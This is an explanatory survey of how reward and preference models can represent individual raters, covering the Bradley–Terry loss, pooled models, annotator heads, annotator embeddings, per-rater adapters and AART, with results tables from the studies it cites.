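# Modeling individual raters in preference models with annotator heads, annotator embeddings and mixtures

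## What does a preference model lose when it averages its raters?

A reward model, or preference model, is a program that scores a response to a prompt. The score should be higher the more people like the response. Companies that build chatbots train the model on comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. After training on many thousands of these choices, the model can score responses that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the chatbot until its responses score well, so the reward model's errors about what people like affect the chatbot too.

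Raters (also called annotators, labelers or users) are the people who make the choices, and their tastes differ. Standard practice is to fit one score to everyone's choices combined, as if a single person had made them all. The result is a pooled model. Other models predict each rater's choices separately. How much they can improve on a pooled model depends on how much information is lost by pooling.

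### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A and B are two responses to the same prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points raises it to 90%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. As Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), comparisons can only reveal differences between scores.

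Training turns the formula into a penalty. For each comparison the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This loss is close to zero when the chosen response leads by a wide margin and 0.69 when the scores are level. When the model has the order badly wrong, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the size of the error. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this loss in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They took a language model that could already summarize Reddit posts, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained the whole model on human choices between summaries. The network beneath that layer, called the backbone, turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers. If the backbone stays fixed, training reduces to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' lists.

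The loss doesn't depend on which rater gave each label. When two raters disagree about a pair, their loss terms push the score gap in opposite directions. The total loss for the pair is lowest when the predicted probability that a response is preferred equals its share of the votes.

### Ten raters and one score

Suppose ten raters each label the same number of pairs. Seven like short answers and pick the concise response 90% of the time, while three like detail and pick it 10% of the time. The concise response then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the votes, which is the best single prediction a pooled model can make for all ten raters. It corresponds to a score gap of about two thirds of a point, which is wrong for every rater, since the true gap is +2.2 for each of the seven and −2.2 for each of the three.

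The usual measure of success is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the rater's chosen response the higher score. The pooled model always puts the concise response first, so it is right 90% of the time for the majority, 10% for the minority, and 66% overall. A model that also receives the rater's identity would be right 90% of the time for all ten raters. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and it exists because each rater departs from habit one time in ten, whether from fatigue, haste or having no clear preference. The personalization gain is the accuracy with the rater-specific part minus the accuracy of a pooled model trained on the same data. Here it averages 24 points, with no gain for seven people and 80 points for three. Knowing the rater's identity also lowers the loss per comparison, from 0.64 for the pooled model to 0.33, while tossing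 a coin gives 0.69.

The pooled model averages raters' votes rather than their scores, so it loses how strongly each rater prefers a response. Suppose the seven raters who prefer the concise response pick it 75% of the time, while the other three pick it 2% of the time. The concise response still wins 53% of the votes and the pooled model still ranks it first, but the average of the ten raters' score gaps now favors the detailed one. This assumes that a gap of a given size means the same for every rater, which comparisons alone cannot establish. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, raise the same concern about a majority with a weak preference and a minority with a great deal to lose.

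The example is also a favorable case for modeling individuals. Ten raters who each pick the concise response 66% of the time would produce the same vote share, but knowing which of them was choosing would not help predict the choice. Distinguishing the two situations requires several choices from the same person and a record of who made them, not just vote totals. Real groups fall between these extremes, and the gains from modeling individuals have so far been small on human data.

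### How pooled models score contested pairs

A prediction of 66% would at least indicate that raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the scores of real reward models indicate this too. They used individual votes from two datasets of human judgments: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs and four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five raters per pair. Raters took opposite sides on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after they excluded pairs on which people had at most a slight preference.

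They then sorted samples of the contested pairs by hand. Length was the most common source of disagreement, present in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Factual errors and broken outputs were present in only 14% and 24% of those samples, respectively. Most of the disagreements therefore came from taste or from different reasonable readings of a vague prompt, and more careful raters would not have removed them.

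Next they trained reward models from Llama-3-8B, an open language model, once on the majority label for each pair and once on every individual vote. The figures below give the average probability, over new MultiPref pairs, that the model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| New MultiPref pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree | 79% | 67% |
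| Raters disagree | 80% | 66% |
| Raters disagree strongly | 82% | 69% |

Training on all the votes lowered the model's confidence by about as much on agreed pairs as on contested ones. The result on HelpSteer2 was slightly better, with 72% on agreed pairs and 68% on contested ones. Each row of the table covers fewer than 200 pairs, so a difference of a point or two means little. A second test measured whether a small score gap could identify the strongly contested pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models trained on all votes scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. Two much larger ready-made reward models did not beat chance on MultiPref either, scoring 0.49 and 0.40.

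The Bradley–Terry formula does not force this outcome, since it allows a prediction of 55% on a contested pair. But to make that prediction, the model has to recognize from the text alone that a new pair will divide people, and these models had not learned to. A model can partly learn to do this. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues had the model output a mean and a spread for each response, its detection score rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy.

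Two 2026 studies address the same point with newer models. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, confirmed that training on vote shares yields smaller score gaps than training on majority labels. They compared the gaps over all pairs together, so their result doesn't show whether gaps shrink more for contested pairs than for agreed ones. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, using vote shares instead of majority labels lowered the accuracy of a MultiPref-trained model by four points (from 76% to 72%) and raised that of a HelpSteer3-trained model by two. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small model on 25 random subsets of human comparisons. On comparisons from the training set, its success rose with the strength of the rater's preference. On held-out comparisons, its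 success varied little with preference strength, except at the extremes. This result concerns the strength of one person's preference, not agreement between people, but it fits the 2024 finding that on new pairs, a pooled model's scores are a poor guide to how clear-cut the choice is.

Even a good estimate of spread would leave most of the problem unsolved, because it would show that raters disagree about a response but not which of them like it. A chatbot needs that information to serve one of the three raters who love detail.

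### Five ways to keep raters apart

Annotator heads give each rater a separate output layer on a shared backbone. The score for rater j is w_j · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the backbone's vector for prompt x and response y, and w_j is rater j's own weight vector. Annotator embeddings instead learn one vector per rater and feed it into a shared model along with the text. According to *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of models of annotator disagreement, embeddings work better than separate heads when there are thousands of raters who each gave few labels.

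Reward factorization writes each rater's reward as a weighted sum of a few reward functions that all raters share. A new rater adds only a few weights to estimate, so a short questionnaire may be enough. Latent-variable models use a handful of a rater's choices to infer a hidden variable that roughly summarizes the rater's taste. They also estimate how uncertain that summary is, and the reward model uses the summary to score responses. Mixture models assume a few types of rater, each with its own reward, and give every rater a probability of belonging to each type. Two types would completely describe the ten raters above.

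### The data behind the tests

All five designs require a record of who made each choice, which few public datasets include. Research in this field repeatedly uses five datasets, three with choices made by people and two with choices made by software.

| Dataset | Who chooses | Number of raters | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | People | 1,500 | Median of 19 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | People | 3,603 | Median of 67 comparisons |
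| Reddit TL;DR | People | At least 21 hired labelers | Uneven; 64,832 comparisons in all |
| UltraFeedback-P | Simulated | 2 or 4 | 2 to 8 given to the model to identify the user |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | Varies by experiment | Varies by experiment |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw up to four responses to the opening one, and rated each on a slider from 1 to 100. *Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that because every participant had different conversations, no two raters judged the same item. A model can therefore compare two people's tastes only through the different things they asked about. Kirk and colleagues also told the language models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so that length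 would not sway the ratings. The limit suited their purpose, but it leaves much less room for the kind of disagreement that was most common in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has more data per rater. Its raters, hired in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose one of four responses each time. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so their choices can be compared directly. To produce the opening responses, the researchers asked a language model for several that reflect diverse values, because responses sampled in the ordinary way were too similar. They tested the effect of that similarity on PRISM's prompts, replacing human raters with an AI judge that always chose the response closer to a given value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning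 on PRISM's original responses barely moved a model toward the value, with win rates near chance against the unmodified model. With deliberately varied responses, the win rates reached roughly 70–90%. If the candidate responses don't test a preference, it is missing from the data before any averaging, and modeling raters separately cannot recover it.

Reddit TL;DR is a collection of summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They trained their labelers to agree with the researchers, kept those who passed a threshold, and dismissed the weakest. Two labelers still agreed only 72% of the time. Most pairs received a single label, so the data contain few direct disagreements. The hiring process had also filtered out some of the people most likely to disagree.

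The simulated datasets make the problem cleaner than it is. UltraFeedback is a collection of responses scored on several qualities, and Poddar and colleagues turned it into UltraFeedback-P by simulating users who each care about one quality. In the two-user version, one user always picks the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. The researchers then removed every pair on which all users agreed or had no preference. Because the two users disagree on every remaining pair, a model without user identities can only score about 50%. Their pooled model, built on the small language model GPT-2, scored 49.8%. The simulated users also choose consistently unless the experimenter adds noise, so the maximum score with user identities is 100%.

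Tests with PersonalLLM use existing reward models in place of users. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does the same with ordinary UltraFeedback, using eight public reward models as raters. These models are usually trained on preferences pooled from many raters, so the differences between two of them may reflect their training data and design more than any difference between two people.

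A researcher can use any of these sets to test a model on seen or unseen raters. For seen raters, whose labels were used in training, the test is whether the model predicts their remaining choices. Unseen raters are a considerably harder test because the model has only a few labels from each new person, all provided after training. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* reports this harder test with simulated users. Its model trains on some of them and then adapts to held-out ones from, for instance, 50 examples each. A chatbot with a large public serves mostly unseen raters, who have no annotator head until someone trains one.

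## How does a model with one output per rater work?

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2022) introduced the version of annotator heads that later studies have mostly reused. Xu and Jurgens list an earlier model, by Guan and colleagues (2018), that had a head for each labeler and learned weights for combining the heads.

The human raters in the 2022 study labeled single texts instead of comparing chatbot responses. In the Gab Hate Corpus, 18 raters marked 27,665 posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not, with at least three raters per post. In GoEmotions, 82 raters marked the emotions in Reddit comments, with three to five raters per comment. The backbone was BERT-base, a small language model that turns each text into 768 numbers.

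### Three designs

The ensemble design trains a complete, separate network for each rater, using only that rater's labels. Training 18 networks for 18 raters on four fifths of the Gab data took 158 minutes, compared with 20.5 minutes for one network trained on majority votes.

The multi-label design has a single output layer that returns 18 probabilities, one per rater. The multi-task design has a separate output layer for each rater on a shared backbone, and each layer returns a probability for "hate" and one for "not hate". Both took about 22 minutes to train.

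For a yes-or-no question, these last two designs can express exactly the same predictions. The separate two-output layer converts two scores into two probabilities, but only the difference between the scores matters, so one entry in the vector is enough. If one design does better, the difference comes from training.

### The loss and one training step

Most raters never see most items, so the table of labels is largely empty. The loss skips the gaps:

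loss = Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ A(i)} ℓ(y_ij, p_j(x_i)).

Here A(i) is the set of raters who labeled item i, y_ij is rater j's label, p_j(x_i) is the probability that rater j's head predicts, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. Missing labels are left out of the loss rather than counted as a yes or a no.

Suppose only raters 2, 5 and 11 labeled a post, and rater 2 called it hate speech while the other two did not. The backbone turns the post into a vector h, and each head computes p_j = sigmoid(w_j · h). If the three heads give probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, their losses are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.22, which add up to 0.94. The errors, meaning prediction minus label, are −0.3, +0.3 and +0.2. Training subtracts a small multiple of h, proportional to the error, from each of these heads' weights, so w_2 moves toward h while w_5 and w_11 move away from it. The other 15 heads do not change.

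All three heads contribute to the backbone's gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is −0.3 w_2 + 0.3 w_5 + 0.2 w_11. If raters 2 and 5 have opposite tastes, so that w_5 = −w_2, the first two terms add up to −0.6 w_2. Their opposite labels then change the backbone in the same direction, strengthening the feature they disagree about. In a pooled model, the gradients from their two labels would cancel at a prediction of 50%. Because the heads share a backbone, each rater's head also benefits from labels on posts that rater never saw.

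### Results on seven tasks

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on detecting hate speech and six emotions, each as a separate yes-or-no task. They compared it with a network trained on the raters' majority labels. For the comparison, they took the majority vote of the heads' predictions and checked it against the raters' majority label. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged texts that were correctly flagged with the share of texts that should have been flagged and were.

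| Task | Majority-vote training, all raters | Heads, all raters | Majority-vote training, 53 raters | Heads, 53 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 57.3 | 59.5 | – | – |
| Anger | 40.4 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 42.8 |
| Disgust | 38.8 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 35.8 |
| Fear | 59.0 | 55.0 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Joy | 47.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
| Sadness | 49.2 | 50.4 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Surprise | 41.0 | 39.0 | 39.4 | 40.2 |

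Heads scored clearly higher on hate speech, where the multi-label design scored 56.9 and the ensemble 53.5. On the emotions, most of the gaps were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the scores are best read as about equal. Sparse data was part of the problem. Of the 82 GoEmotions raters, 29 had fewer than 1,000 training labels and six had fewer than 100. Raters marked fear in only 1.6% of cases and joy in 4.0%, so some heads had no positive examples to learn from. The last two columns include only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each. For these raters, heads scored higher on four emotions instead of two, though still by less than a point.

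All of these results measure how well the heads' combined vote predicts the raters' combined vote. On each rater's own Gab labels, the multi-task heads scored 63.2, the ensemble 60.9 and the multi-label network 60.7. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did not score the majority-trained network on individual labels, so their results can't be used to calculate the gain from personalization.

### Spread between heads as a measure of uncertainty

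If a share q of the heads answers yes, the variance of their answers is q(1 − q), which is zero when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they split evenly. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared this variance with the variance of the human labels. On the Gab posts, the heads' variance tracked real disagreement better than two standard measures of uncertainty: the network's output probability and the variation between reruns with random parts of the network switched off. It also did better on the emotions, except for joy in the full dataset.

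Predicting how much raters disagree does not require separate heads. When the same researchers trained an ordinary one-output network to predict the amount of disagreement directly, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the variance in the human ratings, similar to that of the heads. The heads also predict which raters will be on which side.

The spread was also larger on posts where the heads' vote differed from the majority label, averaging 0.170 compared with 0.049 where it matched, so a moderation system could send high-spread posts to a person. *ACTOR* (2023) computes the heads' uncertainty for raters who have not yet labeled an item, to help decide which labels to collect next. Both uses need reasonably well-trained heads, because heads trained on few labels overfit and can disagree by chance.

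### From labels to comparisons

A reward model already ends in a layer of the right kind. The model that Fang and colleagues built, for instance, has two linear heads on a language-model backbone, one for a response's mean score and one for its spread. With one linear head per rater, each person has separate weights w_j on the backbone's vector φ, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(rater j prefers A to B) = sigmoid(w_j · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)]).

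The loss has the same form as before, but it sums over comparisons instead of texts, and over the raters who made each comparison. In the earlier example of ten raters, suppose one number in φ is higher by 1 for the concise response and the others don't matter. Seven heads would then learn a weight of +2.2 on that number and three would learn −2.2, and the model would reach the noise ceiling for all ten people. A head can also represent how consistently a rater chooses, because doubling all of its weights moves the predicted probabilities further from 50% without changing the ranking of responses.

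Theoretical work on RLHF uses the same structure. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) assumes that each person's true reward is a linear function of a shared representation, with a limit on the size of the weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses one weight vector per type of person and treats the shared features as known. The shared representation is a strong assumption because a head can only reweight the features that the backbone computes. If no feature in φ reflects a wrong drug dosage, a physician's head cannot penalize it.

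A linear reward head needs one weight per backbone feature, so the total number of head weights is the number of features times the number of raters. BERT-base has 768 features and about 110 million parameters, while Llama-3-8B has 4,096 features and 8 billion parameters.

| Design | 10 raters | 1,000 raters | 15,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads on BERT-base | 7,680 | 768,000 | 11.5 million |
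| Heads on Llama-3-8B | 40,960 | 4.1 million | 61.4 million |
| A separate BERT-base per rater | 1.1 billion | 110 billion | 1.65 trillion |

Even 15,000 linear heads add less than 1% to the size of Llama-3-8B, although Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues worried that a head for each rater would become too computationally demanding on a dataset with more than 8,000 raters. The bigger problem is that each rater provides few labels. The median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, and a head on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 weights to set. Annotator embeddings need fewer weights because they represent each rater with a much shorter vector.

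### Where heads did not help

A version of the design did badly in a 2023 competition on learning from disagreement. *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues, 2023) compares this entry with an ordinary BERT network on four datasets of human labels. The competition scored predictions of the majority label by F1 (from 0 to 1) and predictions of the vote split by cross-entropy (lower is better).

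| Dataset | Raters | Training texts | F1, no heads | F1, heads | Cross-entropy, no heads | Cross-entropy, heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 784 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| ArMIS (misogyny, in Arabic) | 3 | 657 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 1.89 |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 8 | 2,398 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 6,592 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.28 |

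Heads did worse on every measure. This was surprising on ArMIS, because its three raters described themselves as a conservative man, a moderate woman and a liberal woman, and each of them labeled every tweet. Vitsakis and colleagues suspected that the small number of texts was one cause, since the original study had tens of thousands. They also suspected the summed loss, because the total stayed fairly steady during training while the losses of individual heads fluctuated widely, so the heads may have been pushing the backbone in conflicting directions. The problem was plainer on MD-Agreement, where raters gave anywhere from one to 1,988 labels each and 91% of them were missing from at least one of the training, development and test sets.

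Their training settings may also have contributed. They give the learning rate as 1^−8, presumably meaning 10^−8, which is extremely low. On HS-Brexit, both of their BERT networks scored below 0.5, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.86.

Vitsakis and colleagues replied that the competition scored models on matching the overall level of disagreement, whereas their model aimed to predict individual views. They are right that the metric ignores who gave which label. If two raters disagree on a tweet and the model swaps their labels, it still predicts a 50–50 split and gets a perfect cross-entropy score. But a model that predicted every rater correctly would also predict every split correctly. The metric can therefore explain why accurate heads gained no advantage, but it is a weaker explanation for why these heads did worse. One of their own checks also counts against their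 reply. When they used only the heads of the people who had labeled each text, the scores on ConvAbuse and MD-Agreement got worse, though accurate heads should have improved them.

The reply can be tested by scoring heads on individual labels, as *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) did on seven datasets, including all four from the competition. Compared with what appears to be a text classifier without rater information, heads gained two to three points of F1 on the Gab posts, HS-Brexit and MD-Agreement. They were roughly level on GoEmotions and on a set of Reddit verdicts about social behavior, and lost about four points on ConvAbuse and five on ArMIS. So the competition's metric had hidden a gain from heads on HS-Brexit and MD-Agreement, but not on ConvAbuse or ArMIS. A simpler method, which adds one learned token for the rater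 to the text, beat heads on all seven datasets by about two to six points.

In *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the competition's organizers called for more thought about how to score such models and whether modeling individuals is useful at all. The organizers of the next edition raised both questions again in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025).

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested a compromise for large pools of raters, with one head for each group of raters who tend to agree. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Majority Voting* on 40 datasets in 18 languages. They measured how often each pair of raters agreed on the items both had labeled, grouped the raters accordingly, and trained on each group's majority label. In their Nigerian Pidgin data, 11 raters became three groups. They report that grouping gave better classification than one head per rater or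 majority voting. However, they scored the models against the majority label, so the result does not show that grouping predicts individual raters' labels better. The method also needs raters who labeled some of the same items, so it cannot be used on PRISM.

### A separate adapter per rater

A head changes only the last step of the computation, while an adapter also changes how the network processes the text before that step. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA, freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, W′ = W + BA. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a rank-2 adapter trains 3,072 numbers instead of 589,824.

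Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained one adapter per person to reproduce the person's labels and the accompanying written explanations. They adapted small versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, using two datasets with four human raters each. In VariErr, raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, and in R2 they scored how close two questions are in meaning. Each rater supplied 251 to 300 training examples.

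After ordinary fine-tuning on the rater's own answers, Chen and colleagues added a second stage, cross-annotator preference optimization (CAPO). For each item, CAPO treats the target rater's answer as preferred and another rater's answer as rejected. The rejected answer is less typical of the target rater, not wrong. The loss has the Bradley–Terry form, and an answer's score measures how much more likely it is under the model being trained than under the first-stage model. To focus the training on explanations, they paired answers with the same label in VariErr and answers with scores at most one point apart in R2.

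Most of the improvement in matching raters' labels came from the first stage, fine-tuning the adapters. With Qwen3 on VariErr, the best prompt containing 50 of the rater's examples matched 54.5% of the rater's labels, the fine-tuned adapters matched 63.8%, and CAPO matched 62.7%. CAPO improved style. An AI judge was asked which of the four raters an answer most resembled. It picked the intended rater 30.0% of the time before CAPO and 32.8% after, while guessing would give 25%. On R2, the rate rose from 51.2% to 56.0%.

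Chen and colleagues also trained a single adapter on everyone's answers, with the rater's ID in the prompt. Its explanations were far harder to tell apart by rater, which they take as support for separate adapters. For the labels alone, the case is much weaker:

| Labels matched exactly | One shared adapter with rater ID | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|
| VariErr, Qwen3 | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| VariErr, Llama 3.2 | 57.5% | 51.2% |
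| R2, Qwen3 | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| R2, Llama 3.2 | 38.5% | 45.0% |

A much larger Qwen3 model, prompted with 50 examples and a written profile of the rater, matched 65.5% of the VariErr labels without fine-tuning. These results give little reason to use separate adapters in a preference model, which predicts choices rather than prose.

In *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025), this approach takes about 660,000 trainable parameters per rater on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 125 million parameters, so 1,000 raters need 660 million and 15,000 need 9.9 billion. The paper's alternative is a hypernetwork, a small network that produces the weights of another. It takes a learned vector for the rater and another for the layer, and returns the matrices A and B for that layer. Training updates only the hypernetwork, which had 5.3 million parameters for six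 raters and 5.9 million for 819. Each extra rater adds a vector of roughly 768 numbers, so 15,000 raters would bring the total to about 17 million.

Ignatev and colleagues tested the hypernetwork on human labels and compared it with published scores for a network trained on majority votes. When F1 was calculated for each rater and then averaged, the hypernetwork scored higher on MD-Agreement (70.2 versus 66.8) and on a set of tweets labeled for toxicity (73.8 versus 68.6), but lower on a set labeled for irony (53.2 versus 58.6). When all labels were pooled before scoring, it scored higher on all three. On HS-Brexit, it predicted 86.5% of individual labels correctly, about the same as the majority-trained network's 86.8%, while six separately trained adapters reached 77.5%. The hypernetwork saves parameters, but it ran about 16 times slower than an ordinary classifier because it has to generate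 an adapter before using it. It also can't generate an adapter for a new person, because its only information about a rater is an ID from the training data.

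## How does a learned vector for each rater work?

An annotator embedding is one row in a table of trainable numbers, with a row for each rater. The rows start out random. To predict a label, the model looks up the rater's row, combines it with the backbone's vector for the text, and passes the result to an output layer that all raters share. Training adjusts the rows along with the rest of the model. Xu and Jurgens, who trace the approach to Kocoń and colleagues (2021), write its general form as

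P(label | text i, rater j) = softmax(g(h_i, e_j)).

Here h_i is the text's vector, e_j is the rater's row, and g is a function that combines them into one score per label. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Because all raters share g, its form determines which differences between raters the model can represent.

### Annotator embeddings and annotation embeddings

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, compared two kinds of vector with confusingly similar names. The annotator embedding E_a is the rater's row in the table. The annotation embedding E_n has no row. Instead, the model learns one vector v for each possible label and averages the vectors of the labels that the rater gave:

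E_a(j) = row j of the table

E_n(j) = (1 / |K_j|) × Σ_{k ∈ K_j} v(y_kj)

K_j is the set of training examples that rater j labeled, and y_kj is rater j's label for example k. During training, the average leaves out the example the model is predicting, because its label would help give away the answer.

Suppose three raters each mark four posts as "hate" or "not hate", and the two labels have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1).

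| Rater | Labels given | Annotation embedding | What the rater marks as hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hate, 1 not | (0.75, 0.25) | Attacks on a religion |
| 2 | 1 hate, 3 not | (0.25, 0.75) | Open threats |
| 3 | 3 hate, 1 not | (0.75, 0.25) | Swearing |

Raters 1 and 3 get the same annotation embedding, because the average depends only on how often a rater used each label. Their annotator embeddings can differ, so a model could learn that one reacts to religion and the other to swearing, though it would need far more than four labels from each. The average has the practical advantage that, once the label vectors are trained, the model can compute it for a new rater without further training.

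Annotation embeddings are poorly suited to preference data. The label in a comparison is "first" or "second", so if the responses appear in random order, the average of a rater's labels measures little more than a habit of picking the first one. Sarumi and colleagues averaged the texts instead. They initialized each rater's learned token with two mean vectors, one of the texts the rater had marked yes and one of those marked no. A randomly initialized token scored higher on six of their seven datasets, by up to ten points, and about the same on the seventh.

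Deng and colleagues add the rater's vector at the model's input, to the vector of the first token, after multiplying it by a weight:

α = (W_s s) · (W_a E_a).

Here s is the average of the text's token vectors, and W_s and W_a are learned matrices. The weight lets a rater's vector matter a lot for one text and hardly at all for another. On a dataset of sentiment labels, removing the weight cut the accuracy of annotator embeddings from 60.2% to 46.1%, slightly below a model that saw only the text. On the MD-Agreement tweets, removing it raised accuracy by about a point.

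### Accuracy on TID-8

Deng and colleagues tested both vectors on TID-8, a collection of eight existing human-labeled datasets. The table shows the percentage of individual raters' labels that BERT-base predicted correctly. The text-only model was trained on the same individual labels but without rater identities, so differences from it measure the gain from personalization. The third column shows the results of always predicting the rater's most common label, regardless of the text.

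| Dataset | Raters | Rater's usual label | Text only | With annotation embedding | With annotator embedding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends QIA (indirect answers) | 3 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Pejorative (insulting words) | 3 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.3 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| HS-Brexit (hate speech) | 6 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 87.7 |
| GoEmotions | 82 | 41.3 | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
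| CommitmentBank (inference) | 496 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 44.4 |
| MD-Agreement (offensive tweets) | 819 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Humor (which text is funnier) | 1,059 | 45.7 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.2 | 53.9 |
| Sentiment (five-point scale) | 1,481 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 64.6 |

The best version gained about 4 points on CommitmentBank and Humor, 7 on GoEmotions and 17 on Sentiment. Annotator embeddings did best on emotions and humor, which Deng and colleagues attribute to how personal those reactions are. Annotation embeddings did best on MD-Agreement and formed visible clusters of raters. Using both was worse than using neither on Humor. The datasets with three raters left little room for improvement. In Friends QIA, raters disagreed on only four of about 5,600 examples.

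Much of the 17-point gain on Sentiment may come from how people use a five-point scale, because always guessing a rater's usual label on that dataset beats a model that reads the text. Deng and colleagues also found signs that some raters favor the moderate labels in both directions. A preference model trained on comparisons has no such habits to learn. Humor, where raters compared two texts, is the closest of the eight datasets to preference data, and the gain there was 4 points.

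In an ablation, the researchers trained BERT-base with the text and both vectors, then withheld either the text or the vectors at test time. Accuracy was highest with all the inputs, which supports the same conclusion as the table. But a model that has learned to rely on two inputs usually does badly without one of them, so the table's text-only column, which comes from a model trained on text alone, is a fairer guide to how accurate a model can be with only the text.

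Writing the rater's ID into the text lowered BERT-base's accuracy on all eight datasets, including by ten points on MD-Agreement. Sarumi and colleagues used a dedicated token for each rater, which raised F1 on MD-Agreement. A likely reason for the difference is that the language model splits a written number into pieces that many raters' IDs share, while a dedicated token has its own trainable embedding.

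### AART and raters with few labels

Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, use a simpler combination. Their model, AART, adds the rater's vector to the backbone's finished vector for the text, h(x) + e_j, and feeds the sum to one shared classification layer. Most of the design is in the loss:

loss = label loss + λ Σ_j ‖e_j‖ + α Σ_{j,j′} C(j, j′).

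The label loss is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second term penalizes long vectors, which keeps a rater with few labels close to zero, where the prediction depends on the text alone. The third term, a contrastive loss, compares raters who labeled the same text. It pulls together the vectors of two raters who gave the same label and pushes apart those who disagreed:

C(j, j′) = −log [exp(−d(j, j′)² / τ) / Σ_k exp(−d(j, k)² / τ)].

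Here d is the distance between two raters' vectors, τ is a constant, and the sum covers j′ and the raters who disagreed with j. If τ = 1 and there is one rater who agreed with j and one who disagreed, both at distance 1, the loss is 0.69. Moving the rater who disagreed to distance 2 lowers the loss to 0.05. This term requires raters who judged the same items, so it would work on Community Alignment but not on PRISM.

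Mokhberian and colleagues tested AART on three sets of human labels. The scores below are F1 scores, calculated for each rater and then averaged, so a rater with ten labels counts as much as one with a thousand.

| Dataset | Labels per rater (mean) | Majority-vote training | Heads | AART, no contrastive loss | AART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Agreement | 60 | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 192 | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.5 | 59.7 |
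| Toxicity | 35 | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.6 | 71.1 |

AART gained one to three points over majority-vote training, though the gain on the irony dataset is within the variation between runs. Annotator heads scored below majority-vote training on all three datasets by this measure, but beat it by two to seven points when every label counted equally. The heads evidently predicted the busiest raters' labels well and the other raters' labels badly. AART's lead over heads was smallest on irony, where nearly every rater had supplied about 200 labels.

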